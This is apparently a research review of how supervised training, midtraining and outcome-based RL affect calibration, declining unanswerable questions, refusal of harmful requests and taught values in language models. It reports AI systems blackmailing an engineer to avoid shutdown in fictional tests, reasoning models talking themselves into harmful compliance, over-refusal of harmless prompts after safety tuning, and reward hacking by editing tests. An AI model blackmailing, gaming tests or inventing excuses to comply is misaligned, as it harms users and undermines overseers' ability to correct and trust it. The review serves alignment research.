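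SFT before RL can improve the calibration of a model's stated confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled 50 responses per question from Qwen3-8B and replaced the confidence stated in each with the average of the success rate on that question and the response's own result (1 or 0). If 40% of the attempts had succeeded, a right response got 70% and a wrong one 20%. They chose equal numbers of examples for each confidence value and trained the model on the reasoning only where the answer was right. After RL with the combined reward, the calibration error was 8.6 percentage points on mathematics, compared with 14.5 without this SFT, and 18.2 on other subjects, compared with 31.2. The SFT also improved calibration with four other RL methods. All five methods rewarded calibration, so the study doesn't show whether calibrated confidence learned from examples would survive RL that rewards only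 answers.

### Declining to answer

A model that declines a solvable problem gets zero reward, the same as for a wrong answer. If a guess has probability p of being right, its average reward is p, so guessing is better than declining whenever p is above zero. The second premise of the persistence argument fails completely here, because declining is never correct on a problem that has an answer.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) measured how reinforcement learning affects whether models admit ignorance. They trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 contest problems and used o3-mini to make similar problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

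In one such problem, one number is erased from a run of consecutive positive integers, and the rest average 35 7/17. The altered problem omits the condition that the run starts at 1. A model trained only on answerable problems assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37. That answer fits, but so does 7, if the integers run from 1 to 69.

Song and colleagues report that ordinary RL could cut how often models declined to answer unanswerable problems by more than 80%. The rates were low to begin with. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, declined 30% of one set of these problems before RL and 8% after. This model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been through post-training, so RL largely removed whatever they had learned there about admitting ignorance.

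The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarded the model for declining those. Each cell shows the result of ordinary RL followed by the result with this mixture:

| Model | Declines unanswerable mathematics | Declines unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
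| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

The mixture changes when declining has a higher expected reward than answering. If the model assigns probability u to a problem being unanswerable, and would solve it with probability p if it is answerable, then the expected reward is u for declining and (1 − u)p for answering. For a problem it could solve half the time, declining is better once u is above a third. The threshold is lower for harder problems, so a model might also start to decline difficult problems that do have answers. That could explain part of the loss on AMC 2023. But Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost ten points on that test while hardly ever declining mathematics problems, and the test has only 40 questions, so some of the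 loss may be noise.

The smallest model barely learned to decline, perhaps because it wrote "I don't know" too rarely for RL to reinforce it. With 30% unanswerable problems instead of 10%, its average rate of declining across the three unanswerable test sets rose to about 90%.

The researchers conclude from the models' responses to the factual questions that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But those questions were all unanswerable, and the other tests were all mathematics. A model that had learned to decline every question outside mathematics would have scored just as well.

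### Newer models

These four models date from 2024. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the same kind of unanswerable mathematics problem to two later reasoning models. Qwen3-4B declined only 5.5% of them, while Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL declined 40.6%. Both declined more than half of a set of unanswerable factual questions. So the weakness persists in newer models, but it varies a lot between models and subjects. The study didn't test either model before its original RL, so we can't tell from it how much of the weakness came from rewarding answers.

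The researchers then trained both models further with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. A quarter of the mathematics problems were unanswerable. Afterwards, the two models declined to answer 74% to 84% of the unanswerable test problems, depending on the training version.

A reward of 0.1 makes declining worthwhile whenever the chance of a right answer is below 10%. The results on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, fit this well. Before training, Qwen3-4B answered 2.7% of the questions correctly and 70.6% wrongly. After training, it answered at most 1.8% correctly, but only between 5% and 13% wrongly. On TriviaQA, where it knew more of the answers, its wrong answers fell from 65.9% to between 19% and 29%, while its correct answers rose from 33.7% to between 41% and 45%. Because these questions do have answers, the results are better evidence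 that a model can learn which questions to decline than Song and colleagues had.

MiMo also learned quickly to decline to answer. Its rate of wrong answers on TriviaQA fell steeply within the first 40 training steps, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only after that.

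## Refusal of harmful requests after reasoning training

Training problems in mathematics and programming don't include requests for help with crimes, so RL on these problems never rewards or penalises refusing them. If the persistence argument's fourth premise is right, and what holds on the training problems holds on other prompts, a model should refuse harmful requests as often after this training as before. The formula Cho and colleagues derived predicts the same, but it doesn't account for updates on one kind of prompt changing responses to another.

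### Harmful responses before and after RL

Cho and colleagues compared six models that had gone through outcome-based RL, five on mathematics and one on programming, with the models they had started from. They also tested s1.1-32B and OpenThinker-32B, which other teams had made by SFT on reasoning traces. A classifier judged the responses to 1,418 prompts from five sets. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses for the models that started from Qwen2.5's chat versions, with the number of prompts in brackets:

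| Model | Broad mix (1,000) | Hate speech (178) | Controversial topics (40) | Physical safety (100) | Harmful questions (100) | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 27.0 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| After RL on mathematics | 17.1 | 10.1 | 7.5 | 34.0 | 13.0 | 16.9 |
| After RL on programming | 14.9 | 10.3 | 12.8 | 28.2 | 14.4 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 16.0 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
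| After RL on mathematics | 15.7 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 13.8 |
| After SFT (OpenThinker-32B) | 27.5 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 35.0 | 33.0 | 25.0 |
| After SFT (s1.1-32B) | 50.3 | 20.2 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 45.0 | 44.1 |

Cho and colleagues report that RL lowered the rate of harmful responses by 3.2 percentage points on average, while SFT raised it by about 25. But all of the improvement under RL comes from two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful responses to about 60% of the prompts and so had plenty of room to improve. The other four models got slightly worse, by 0.6 to 4.0 points. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rise on the largest set is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. RL on answers therefore probably reduces refusal somewhat, but far less than SFT did in these two cases.

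The test was also fairly gentle. Cho and colleagues used early stopping for the models they trained, which may have kept those models from changing much. Each prompt was a single message, with no system instructions and no follow-up from a persistent user. Three of the six RL models started from versions without chat training, which had little tendency to refuse that RL could weaken, and even Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful responses to one prompt in seven. The SFT and RL models also learned from different data, which makes it hard to say what caused the gap between them.

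Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, found a similarly small effect in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. RL on mathematics, applied directly to the pretrained model, changed the share of unsafe answers from 39.0% to 35.1% on one set of harmful prompts (SORRY-Bench) and from 35.4% to 39.2% on another (AILuminate). RL on other tasks had much larger effects. The shares on the two sets fell to 10.3% and 13.9% after RL on instruction following, and rose to 55.7% and 59.3% after RL on general requests. An answer with no useful content counts as safe here, so a low share of unsafe answers doesn't always mean that the model refused. Still, these differences suggest that a finding about RL on mathematics may not hold for RL on other tasks.

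### Models that argue themselves into complying

The damage from reasoning training can be much worse than in Cho and colleagues' tests. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) gave 313 harmful requests to nine reasoning models and to the ordinary models they were trained from. The ordinary models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, and the reasoning models to between 60% and 95%. An answer counted as harmful if it contained even one non-trivial detail about how to carry out the request. This strict scoring may partly explain why the rates are higher than the 44% that Cho and colleagues found for s1.1-32B.

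In 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, the reasoning contained an excuse for complying. The model assumed that the user was a researcher, or that the question was hypothetical, though the user hadn't said so. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, after the jailbreaks people use to get around safety training. They found none of the usual excuses in the 1,000 traces behind the s1.1 models, so those models can't have copied them from the examples.

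Most of the nine models learned to reason by imitation. Five had SFT alone, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning had SFT and RL, and the training of a small coding model is unknown. Yong and Bach list the other two as products of RL alone, but note that one of them, Nvidia's Nemotron, started from a model distilled from R1. That leaves UniReason, a 14-billion-parameter model, as the only evidence here that RL on mathematics can do this without SFT on reasoning traces. This evidence is uncertain because Yong and Bach give UniReason's starting point only as Qwen3-14B, which exists both as a raw pretrained model and as a safety-trained one, and the raw model would have refused less to begin with.

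Yong and Bach found that the models could still recognize harmful requests, correctly classifying the same requests as safe or unsafe 95% to 99% of the time. To find out what had changed, the researchers looked for two directions in the models' internal activations, one that tracks willingness to comply and one that tracks how harmful the request appears. On harmful requests, s1.1-7B scored high on compliance before it generated any text, whereas the Qwen model it was trained from scored very low.

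On average, a sentence containing an excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. When the researchers had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer made an excuse, both changes nearly disappeared. Artificially raising perceived harm after an excuse also restored many refusals. These results are good evidence that excuses further increase compliance. But at least 40% of the harmful answers came without any excuse, so the general rise in compliance may be the larger problem.

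### The same solutions with and without the thinking

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, came closer to isolating the cause. They fine-tuned three pretrained models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with correct solutions by Qwen3-32B. They used two versions of the data with the same problems and final write-ups, but only one included Qwen3-32B's long thinking.

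Training on the long version improved reasoning broadly. Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 14.7% to 66.0% on AIME 2024, from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming benchmark, and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions. The same training also made all three models much more likely to answer harmful requests. Training on the short version improved reasoning less and reduced safety much less.

The models trained on the long traces produced excuses too. Ren and colleagues used fixed rules to search for excuses and found them in 67.3% of responses to harmful requests, compared with 31.0% after training on the short version and 6.3% before training. Some of this difference is probably because longer responses have more room for an excuse. Excuses and harmful answers rose together during training on the long traces (a correlation of 0.98), but two things that both grow with training are often strongly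 correlated.

Ren and colleagues suggest that training on long traces makes a model keep looking for ways around obstacles, and that when a request is harmful, the obstacle is its own tendency to refuse. This fits the content of the traces, since mathematics problems nearly always have an answer and giving up is never the right response. However, their models had no safety training, so the refusals that were lost came from pretraining text. Deliberately trained refusals might be more durable, although Yong and Bach's results for s1.1 are not encouraging.

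### Imitation, distance or long reasoning

SFT on long traces differs from RL in at least three ways that could affect refusal. It imitates text from another source, usually changes the model more, and teaches a long style of reasoning that the model may not have had.

Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because the students trained on Ren and colleagues' short solutions were imitating too. How a response begins may also matter. Latif and colleagues cite evidence that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens, where a model starts either to refuse or to help. SFT on reasoning traces teaches a model to begin every response by working on the task, and the model could carry that habit over to harmful requests. GRPO gives almost no training signal on an opening that all of a model's responses share, so it would instill little of this habit. None of these studies tested this, but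 counting the first words of responses before and after training would be an easy first test.

More direct evidence links forgetting to how far training moves a model from its starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the new and old models, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. *Retaining by Doing* included two safety datasets among the tasks it checked for forgetting. For its 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, SFT on a larger model's responses lowered the average score on untrained tasks by 5.6 to 38.5 points, while GRPO lowered it by at most 3.4. These averages combine safety with other abilities, so they don't show how much each method reduced refusal.

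But distance predicts forgetting imperfectly, with a correlation of only 0.52 in the same study. A small Qwen model that trained on its own correct answers to knowledge questions moved a distance of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points on other tasks. When trained with GRPO on Countdown puzzles, it moved 34.9 and lost 0.9. Distances on different tasks aren't strictly comparable, but a gap that large suggests that distance isn't what matters most. Fresh samples seem to matter more, since the model also forgot much less under SFT when it wrote new examples at the start of each pass.

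To see the effect of long reasoning without any change in the weights, Latif and colleagues used Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a thinking phase. These are the percentages of unsafe final answers to the same harmful prompts:

| Qwen3 model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1 | 52.8 |
| 1.7B | 31.7 | 40.8 |
| 4B | 16.4 | 18.9 |
| 8B | 18.3 | 20.0 |

The rise for the largest model could be chance. On SORRY-Bench alone, however, the rises measured by the benchmark's own judge were 14 to 22 points at every model size. Yong and Bach also cite earlier work in which forcing reasoning models to skip their thinking made them much safer. Distance can't explain that difference, because both modes belong to the same model. But a model can learn separate habits for each mode, so the comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of reasoning at length. The student that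 wrote like its teacher only when it saw a certain tag had learned separate habits in this way.

The most plausible explanation is that SFT on long traces weakens refusals mainly through the style of reasoning it teaches. Cho and colleagues' RL models may have kept most of their refusals because they never acquired that style. If so, their results are weak evidence about longer RL runs, in which a model can develop long, persistent reasoning by itself. UniReason might be an example. To separate the explanations, researchers could train one safety-tuned model on the same problems by SFT and by GRPO, stop both runs at the same distance from the starting model, and test each resulting model's refusals with thinking on and off.

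### Teaching safety by example before RL

The damage from SFT is fairly easy to repair with more SFT. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the 1,000 traces used for s1.1-7B and retrained the model from the start. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss in mathematics or science. A Llama model's rate fell from 81.7% to 8.1%. The repair was weaker against deliberate jailbreaks. On a large collection of them, the repaired Qwen model still gave harmful answers 19.7% of the time, down from 90.7%.

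Repairs of this kind can also make a model refuse harmless requests. The 50 examples came from STAR-1, a set of 1,000. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a distilled Qwen model whose developers had used STAR-1 to make it safer, and found that it refused 36.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% for the original model. Training on only 50 examples may well cause fewer of these refusals.

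Very few studies have tested whether safety learned this way survives RL that rewards only answers, because developers who care about safety usually reward it during RL too. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes the common recipe as SFT on safe reasoning followed by RL with a reward for safe answers. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that RL with a safety reward made models safer than SFT on safety traces did. Neither recipe shows what happens without the safety reward. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) write in *It's Just a Small Weapon* that it is unclear whether alignment taught through character training, which gives a model a consistent set of values, survives further RL.

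Safety training might partly protect itself. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) points out that GRPO has little harmful behaviour to strengthen if the model rarely produces any. This matters most when harmful behaviour would earn a reward. On mathematics problems, the risk is that updates to harmless text weaken refusal as a side effect, which the model's reluctance to do harm doesn't prevent.

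The closest thing to a before-and-after test is Latif and colleagues' audit of Olmo 3 Think, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), its developers applied SFT, then preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse responses), then RL. The percentages of unsafe answers after each stage were:

| Stage | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
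| SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Preference tuning | 12.2 | 18.2 |
| RL | 7.6 | 15.3 |

SFT evidently taught the model to refuse, and most of this behavior remained after RL. Compared with the SFT version, the final model gave about six fewer unsafe answers out of 436 on SORRY-Bench and about 18 more out of 1,200 on AILuminate. Preference tuning weakened refusal more than RL did, and RL reversed some of that loss. These results give some support to the argument that learned behavior persists through RL, but Latif and colleagues audited finished models and did not control what each stage contained or rewarded. If the RL stage rewarded anything besides correct answers, that could have helped preserve the refusals.

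Researchers could test this properly by training Yong and Bach's repaired model with GRPO on mathematics alone and measuring its refusals along the way. In about 37% of the model's safe responses, the reasoning still contains an excuse for complying that the model doesn't act on, so even a modest rise in compliance during RL might bring harmful answers back.

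## Aligned values taught before training on answers

Developers want a model to do more than refuse harmful requests, which is a fairly narrow habit. They also want it to be honest, accept correction and leave people in control. They can't write an example for every situation where this matters, so some try to teach broader values before RL begins. Two studies from 2026 tested this on company models. Their results seem to disagree, but the two companies rewarded different things. OpenAI found little of the effect after RL except on questions close to the training material, while Anthropic found that the advantage lasted.

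Both relied on midtraining, which is training on selected documents after pretraining and before SFT and RL. The documents look like ordinary articles, stories or papers, with no user or assistant turns, and the model learns to predict their tokens. They describe how an AI behaves, and the developers hope the model will come to behave the same way.

### Stories about AIs, then RL on mathematics and code

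OpenAI took its documents from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), in which Cameron Tice and colleagues studied whether text about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs makes a model behave the same way. Each document describes an AI choosing a good or bad action in a high-stakes situation and explains the choice. In one, an AI that monitors code written by another AI chooses honesty over deception.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of these documents in a pipeline modeled on the one used for its reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers trained one model of about that size on 230,000 documents about good conduct (roughly 340 million tokens), trained a second on as many documents about bad conduct, and gave a third no such documents. They then trained all three with SFT and outcome-based RL on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions.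 They left out safety training so that no reward for good conduct could hide a loss of it. The three models ended with similar scores on science and programming benchmarks.

The documents clearly affected how the models answered multiple-choice questions about the same kinds of scenario. After RL, the model trained on the good documents chose the better action most often, followed by the model trained without documents and then the model trained on the bad documents. The order was the same on questions from an AI safety textbook, which are slightly less similar to the documents, but the gaps were smaller.

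In chat, the difference between good and bad documents mostly disappeared. OpenAI ran seven tests, including ones for deception in conversations taken from ChatGPT traffic and for willingness to blackmail someone. The model trained on good documents and the model trained on bad ones scored about the same on five of them. The first behaved better on the blackmail test, and the second behaved better on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. Both matched or beat the model trained without the documents on all seven tests.

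Results were even less consistent in tests where the models used tools and acted on their own. The model trained on the good documents behaved best in tests of collusion between AIs and of falsified logs, but worst in a test of checking long documents. On average, the three models did not differ significantly.

Documents about misconduct helped in chat about as much as documents about good conduct. OpenAI suggests that either kind makes the subject more salient to the model, so the model may learn good behaviour more easily during RL. The researchers caution that the documents may only have made the models better at recognising a test.

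Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during RL, whichever documents a model had trained on, even though RL did not reward good conduct. We would not expect this improvement from the persistence argument. By contrast, RL on mathematics slightly weakened refusal in Cho and colleagues' chat models. OpenAI's models had no safety training to lose, and learning to reason may have helped them notice what was wrong in a scenario.

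OpenAI concludes that the documents' effects tend to disappear once a model goes through reasoning training. This could explain the lack of a gap in chat. Alternatively, documents without conversations may never have produced much of a gap there. Comparing the three models just before RL would help distinguish these explanations, but the published summary gives no figures for that stage.

One *Alignment Pretraining* author is more hopeful about the results, stressing that the differences on multiple-choice questions survived heavy RL, that the documents did not reduce capability, and that they helped in chat, especially early in RL. The team made the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question, so better documents might have a larger effect. These points are fair, but the benefit in chat is weak evidence that a value survived, because it appeared whether the AIs in the documents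 behaved well or badly. The author agrees that most of the effect seems to come from salience rather than the character the documents portray.

### A constitution, then RL for harmlessness

Anthropic's work began after its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Opus 4, the largest, did so up to 96% of the time. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. When a scenario gave the model tools and a dilemma, it fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, much of it from science fiction. In support of this explanation, the paper reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

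To change those expectations, the researchers generated documents about Claude's constitution, the text in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and act. They added stories about AIs that live up to it. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on a large set of both, followed by SFT on ordinary conversations, although the documents didn't target the blackmail scenario.

They then tested whether such gains survive RL, starting from four versions of a small Claude model:

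| Version | Documents on the constitution | Conversations used for SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | Generic chats and tasks, mostly harmless uses such as mathematics and coding |
| 2 | yes | The same generic set |
| 3 | yes | High-quality examples of harmless conduct |
| 4 | yes | High-quality answers to questions about the model's values |

All four went through RL. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, the versions that started out more aligned remained more aligned than the others throughout the run. They misbehaved less and did more things that the evaluators considered admirable.

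However, the tasks in this RL stage targeted harmlessness. The researchers chose them because they seemed the most likely to reduce misconduct, which is a reasonable way to test whether the documents add anything to good safety training. But the run is a poor test of the persistence argument, because the reward directly favoured good conduct.

If one version of a model behaves better than another before RL, it can easily still behave better after both are rewarded for good conduct. Suppose, with invented figures, that one version misbehaves in 60% of scenarios and another in 20%, so their odds of misbehaving are 1.5 and 0.25. Under the formula for KL-penalised RL, rewarding good conduct divides both odds by the same factor. If that factor is 4, the odds fall to 0.375 and 0.0625, which means the versions misbehave in 27% and 6% of scenarios.

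The formula also preserves the lead if the reward doesn't depend on conduct at all. In practice, though, a harmlessness reward corrects any drift away from good conduct during training, while a reward for right answers would not. Anthropic's result therefore can't show how much drift there would have been without that correction.

OpenAI's run allowed such drift, but it also differed from Anthropic's in other ways. Its documents described various fictional AIs, while Anthropic's were largely about Claude, the character that the finished model plays. Two of Anthropic's four versions also learned from conversations chosen to show good values. The two results are compatible, because whether a lead lasts can depend on whether the reward supports it. But given the other differences, we can't attribute the different results to the reward alone.

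### Good conduct with and without the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* also compares different kinds of examples. The researchers wrote scenarios that tempt an AI to do something unethical to achieve its goal, such as sabotaging a competing system. They collected about 10,000 responses in which Claude resisted, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The model's average rate of misconduct on three similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

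For a second set, they gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote its responses, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training. These responses discussed the ethics of the situation more often. With the best instructions, misconduct fell to about 3%.

| Examples used for SFT | Size of set | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
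| Resisting temptation | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Resisting temptation, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning. The extra instructions were to be honest and open and to defer to human decisions, so the responses may also have differed in tone or in what Claude did after resisting. A stricter test would be to delete the ethical passages from the better responses and train another model on what remained.

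A different set of examples gives stronger evidence that actions aren't the main thing a model learns. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, so the model has no AI action to copy. About 3 million tokens of this material worked as well as the 85 million tokens of temptation scenarios. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the last step of preparation, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

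The "reasoning" in all these examples is an explanation addressed to the user. The researchers had switched off Claude's thinking mode, but RL on answers mainly changes what a model writes in its thinking. A model can learn different habits with thinking on and off, so good explanations in replies might not carry over to the thinking, or they might persist in replies while the thinking changes.

Kutasov and colleagues' results support the view that reasons help a model behave well in new situations, but they don't show whether reasons also make good behaviour more durable. The researchers measured the advantage of examples with ethical reasoning right after SFT. They measured how well good behaviour survived RL in the four small models, none of which had learned from examples of good conduct with the reasons left out. They did not train one model on actions and another on actions with reasons,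 put both through RL on answers alone, and compare them.

In a smaller experiment, Khursheed and colleagues found little benefit from giving reasons for rules. They used documents, SFT and RL to train versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, each on one of three constitutions with the same five rules. The first constitution gave no reasons. In the second, the stated reason for the rules was that the constitution assigned them. The third derived four of the rules from the fifth, loyalty to America, on the grounds, for instance, that the country's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. When asked to explain certain choices, the models trained on the second and third constitutions gave the reasons they had learned. But all three versions behaved much alike before and after further RL that rewarded breaking a rule.

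Each constitution had only one training run, so small differences could have gone unnoticed. Loyalty to a country is also an odd reason for being honest. The experiment suggests that adding an arbitrary reason isn't enough, but a better one might help.

### Two candidates for the missing test

Model Spec Midtraining, which Li, Wichers and colleagues introduced in 2026, is one place to look for the missing comparison. The method trains a model on documents about its model spec, the written description of how it should behave, before training it on examples of aligned behavior. This is meant to influence what the model learns from those examples. Khursheed and colleagues report that the study compared a spec containing only rules with one that also explained the values behind them, and that the explanations made the model less likely to reinterpret a rule to justify breaking it.

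This is further evidence for including reasons, and it is more direct than Anthropic's because both versions had the same rules. But the comparison used fixed tests rather than another round of RL, so it doesn't show which version would last longer.

In OpenAI's work on beneficial traits, the RL itself teaches the values. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, wrote conversations that each call for one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction or caution about risks. In one, a user about to publish a blog post asks whether a medical study that the model cited earlier is real. A good response withdraws the claim. The researchers replaced 5% of a standard RL mixture with these conversations and rewarded responses that showed the trait.

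The new model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary RL on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The gains carried over between subjects. Training only on conversations about health still reduced cheating on programming tasks. The model also refused more often, but most of the improvement remained when the researchers compared only responses in which neither model refused.

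A control run is more relevant to whether the values survive. It used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. On ten representative tests, it did not significantly improve on ordinary RL, whereas rewarding the traits improved results on seven. Practising on hard ethical cases evidently did little unless the reward favoured handling them well.

The same study also tested persistence in the opposite order, with RL before SFT. The researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical advice and measured how much their general behavior worsened. On one broad measure of alignment, the score fell by 0.36 for a model that had not been through RL, but by only 0.08 for the model trained with trait rewards. This suggests that values taught by RL can withstand later SFT. However, ordinary RL might have given the same protection, since the comparison model had no RL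 of any kind. Jagadeesh and colleagues also did no document training before RL, so the study can't show whether values taught that way survive RL.

| Study | What the model learned | How it learned it | Reward in RL | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | How AIs act in high-stakes situations, well or badly | Documents | Right answers only | Choices in similar scenarios, chat, tool use |
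| Kutasov and colleagues, four versions | Claude's constitution | Documents, with or without high-quality conversations | Harmlessness | Blackmail and similar tests, knowledge of the constitution, automated audits |
| Kutasov and colleagues, types of example | Resisting temptation, with or without ethical reasoning | SFT | No RL in this comparison | Blackmail, sabotage, framing someone for a crime |
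| Li, Wichers and colleagues | Rules, with or without the values behind them | Documents, then SFT | No RL in this comparison | Reinterpreting rules to justify breaking them |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Fifteen beneficial traits | RL | Traits in 5% of the data, a standard mixture in the rest | 53 tests of alignment and benefit to users |

Only OpenAI's run rewarded correct answers alone, and all of its documents explained why the AI acted as it did. So neither candidate provides the missing comparison between documents that explain the AI's actions and documents that only describe them.

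### When two motives earn the same reward

The best available test of whether a motive survives RL on answers uses an invented game. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models on documents about AI dispatchers that assign crews to trading voyages. In one set of documents, the dispatchers follow a charter under which they ignore price and give each voyage to a qualified crew, with priority for whichever has had the least work that year. In another set, the dispatchers keep costs down.

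The researchers then trained the models on assignments where following the charter and minimizing cost lead to the same crew, so a right answer could come from either motive. Afterwards, they tested the models on assignments where the two motives lead to different crews.

With SFT, models learned opposite motives from the same ambiguous examples, depending on which documents they had trained on first. After 8,192 examples, a 110-billion-parameter model trained on the charter documents chose the charter's crew 90% of the time, compared with 37% for a model trained on unrelated documents and 5% for one trained on the low-cost documents.

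The effect was also fragile. When 2% of the examples (164) showed the dispatcher preferring the cheaper crew over the one the charter called for, the model followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%. Yet in conversation this model described the charter as accurately as before and endorsed it about as often, so a developer who only asked the model about its values would not have noticed the change.

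The researchers also replaced SFT with GRPO on the ambiguous assignments, using a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters. With thinking off, the charter documents raised the rate of following the charter by 34% after SFT but by only 8% after GRPO. After GRPO, models came to favour the cheaper crew whether or not they had been trained on the charter documents. Baines and colleagues conclude that the effect of midtraining depends heavily on the training method that follows it.

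The full results can also be read slightly differently. Before any training on assignments, the Gemma model with the charter documents chose the charter's crew 26% of the time, against 17% for the comparison model. RL may therefore have left this 9-point gap roughly unchanged, as the persistence argument predicts, while SFT widened it. This is uncertain because many of the models' answers before the assignment training were unreadable, and because the same results show a gap of only 20 points after SFT, not 34.

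The persistence argument explains the models' overall drift toward the cheaper crew less well. The drift may have occurred because choosing by price is easier than following the charter, which takes several comparisons in a fixed order and is hard to do without writing out the steps. A model that chose by price may therefore have found the right crew more often during training. RL would then have favoured choosing by price, even though both rules give the same correct answer when applied properly.

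With thinking on, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter moderately more often than the comparison model before RL. This lead shrank slightly over 256 steps of RL. In its reasoning, the model often used the charter to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then chose the cheaper crew anyway. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a similar mismatch between a model's words and actions after RL had taught it to cheat.

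These results come from a simple game, mostly with one training run per condition, and a preference about crews is very different from honesty. Khursheed and colleagues cite a more encouraging result for a serious value. In 2025 work by Schoen and others, the effect of training against scheming (secretly working against the developers' wishes) weakened only slightly during further RL on capabilities. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that the effect lasted because the later reward didn't favour scheming.

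Their own experiments don't fully fit that explanation. Along with more serious rules, gpt-oss-20b learned from each constitution to prefer American companies and certain cheeses. The preference for American companies often weakened during later RL, even when the reward didn't conflict with the constitution, while the preference for the cheeses mostly survived. The models had learned both preferences from the same constitution through the same training stages, so a developer can't assume that because one taught value survives RL, the others will too.

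## When the reward pays for what the examples discouraged

Most of the values discussed so far either had no effect on the reward or helped the model earn it, and they often lasted. But obeying a rule can also lower a model's reward. A programming model that leaves the tests alone will fail some tasks that it could have passed by editing them. Traces that break the rule then earn the reward more often than traces that follow it, so the persistence argument's second premise fails in a way that matters for safety.

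Suppose that after SFT, 95% of a model's traces obey a rule and pass the tests 40% of the time. The other 5% break the rule and pass 90% of the time. If training keeps only the traces that pass, as in the earlier filtering example, each round multiplies the odds of rule-breaking by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25:

| Rounds of filtering | Traces that break the rule | Traces that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 43% |
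| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 2 | 21% | 51% |
| 3 | 37% | 59% |
| 4 | 57% | 69% |
| 8 | 97% | 89% |

Rule-breaking exceeds half after four rounds. A developer who watched only the pass rate would see steady progress.

Raising the pass rate of obedient traces would delay the spread of rule-breaking much more than better examples would. If SFT had reduced rule-breaking to 0.5% of traces, it would still exceed half after seven rounds. If obedient traces instead passed 80% of the time, rule-breaking would take 25 rounds to exceed half.

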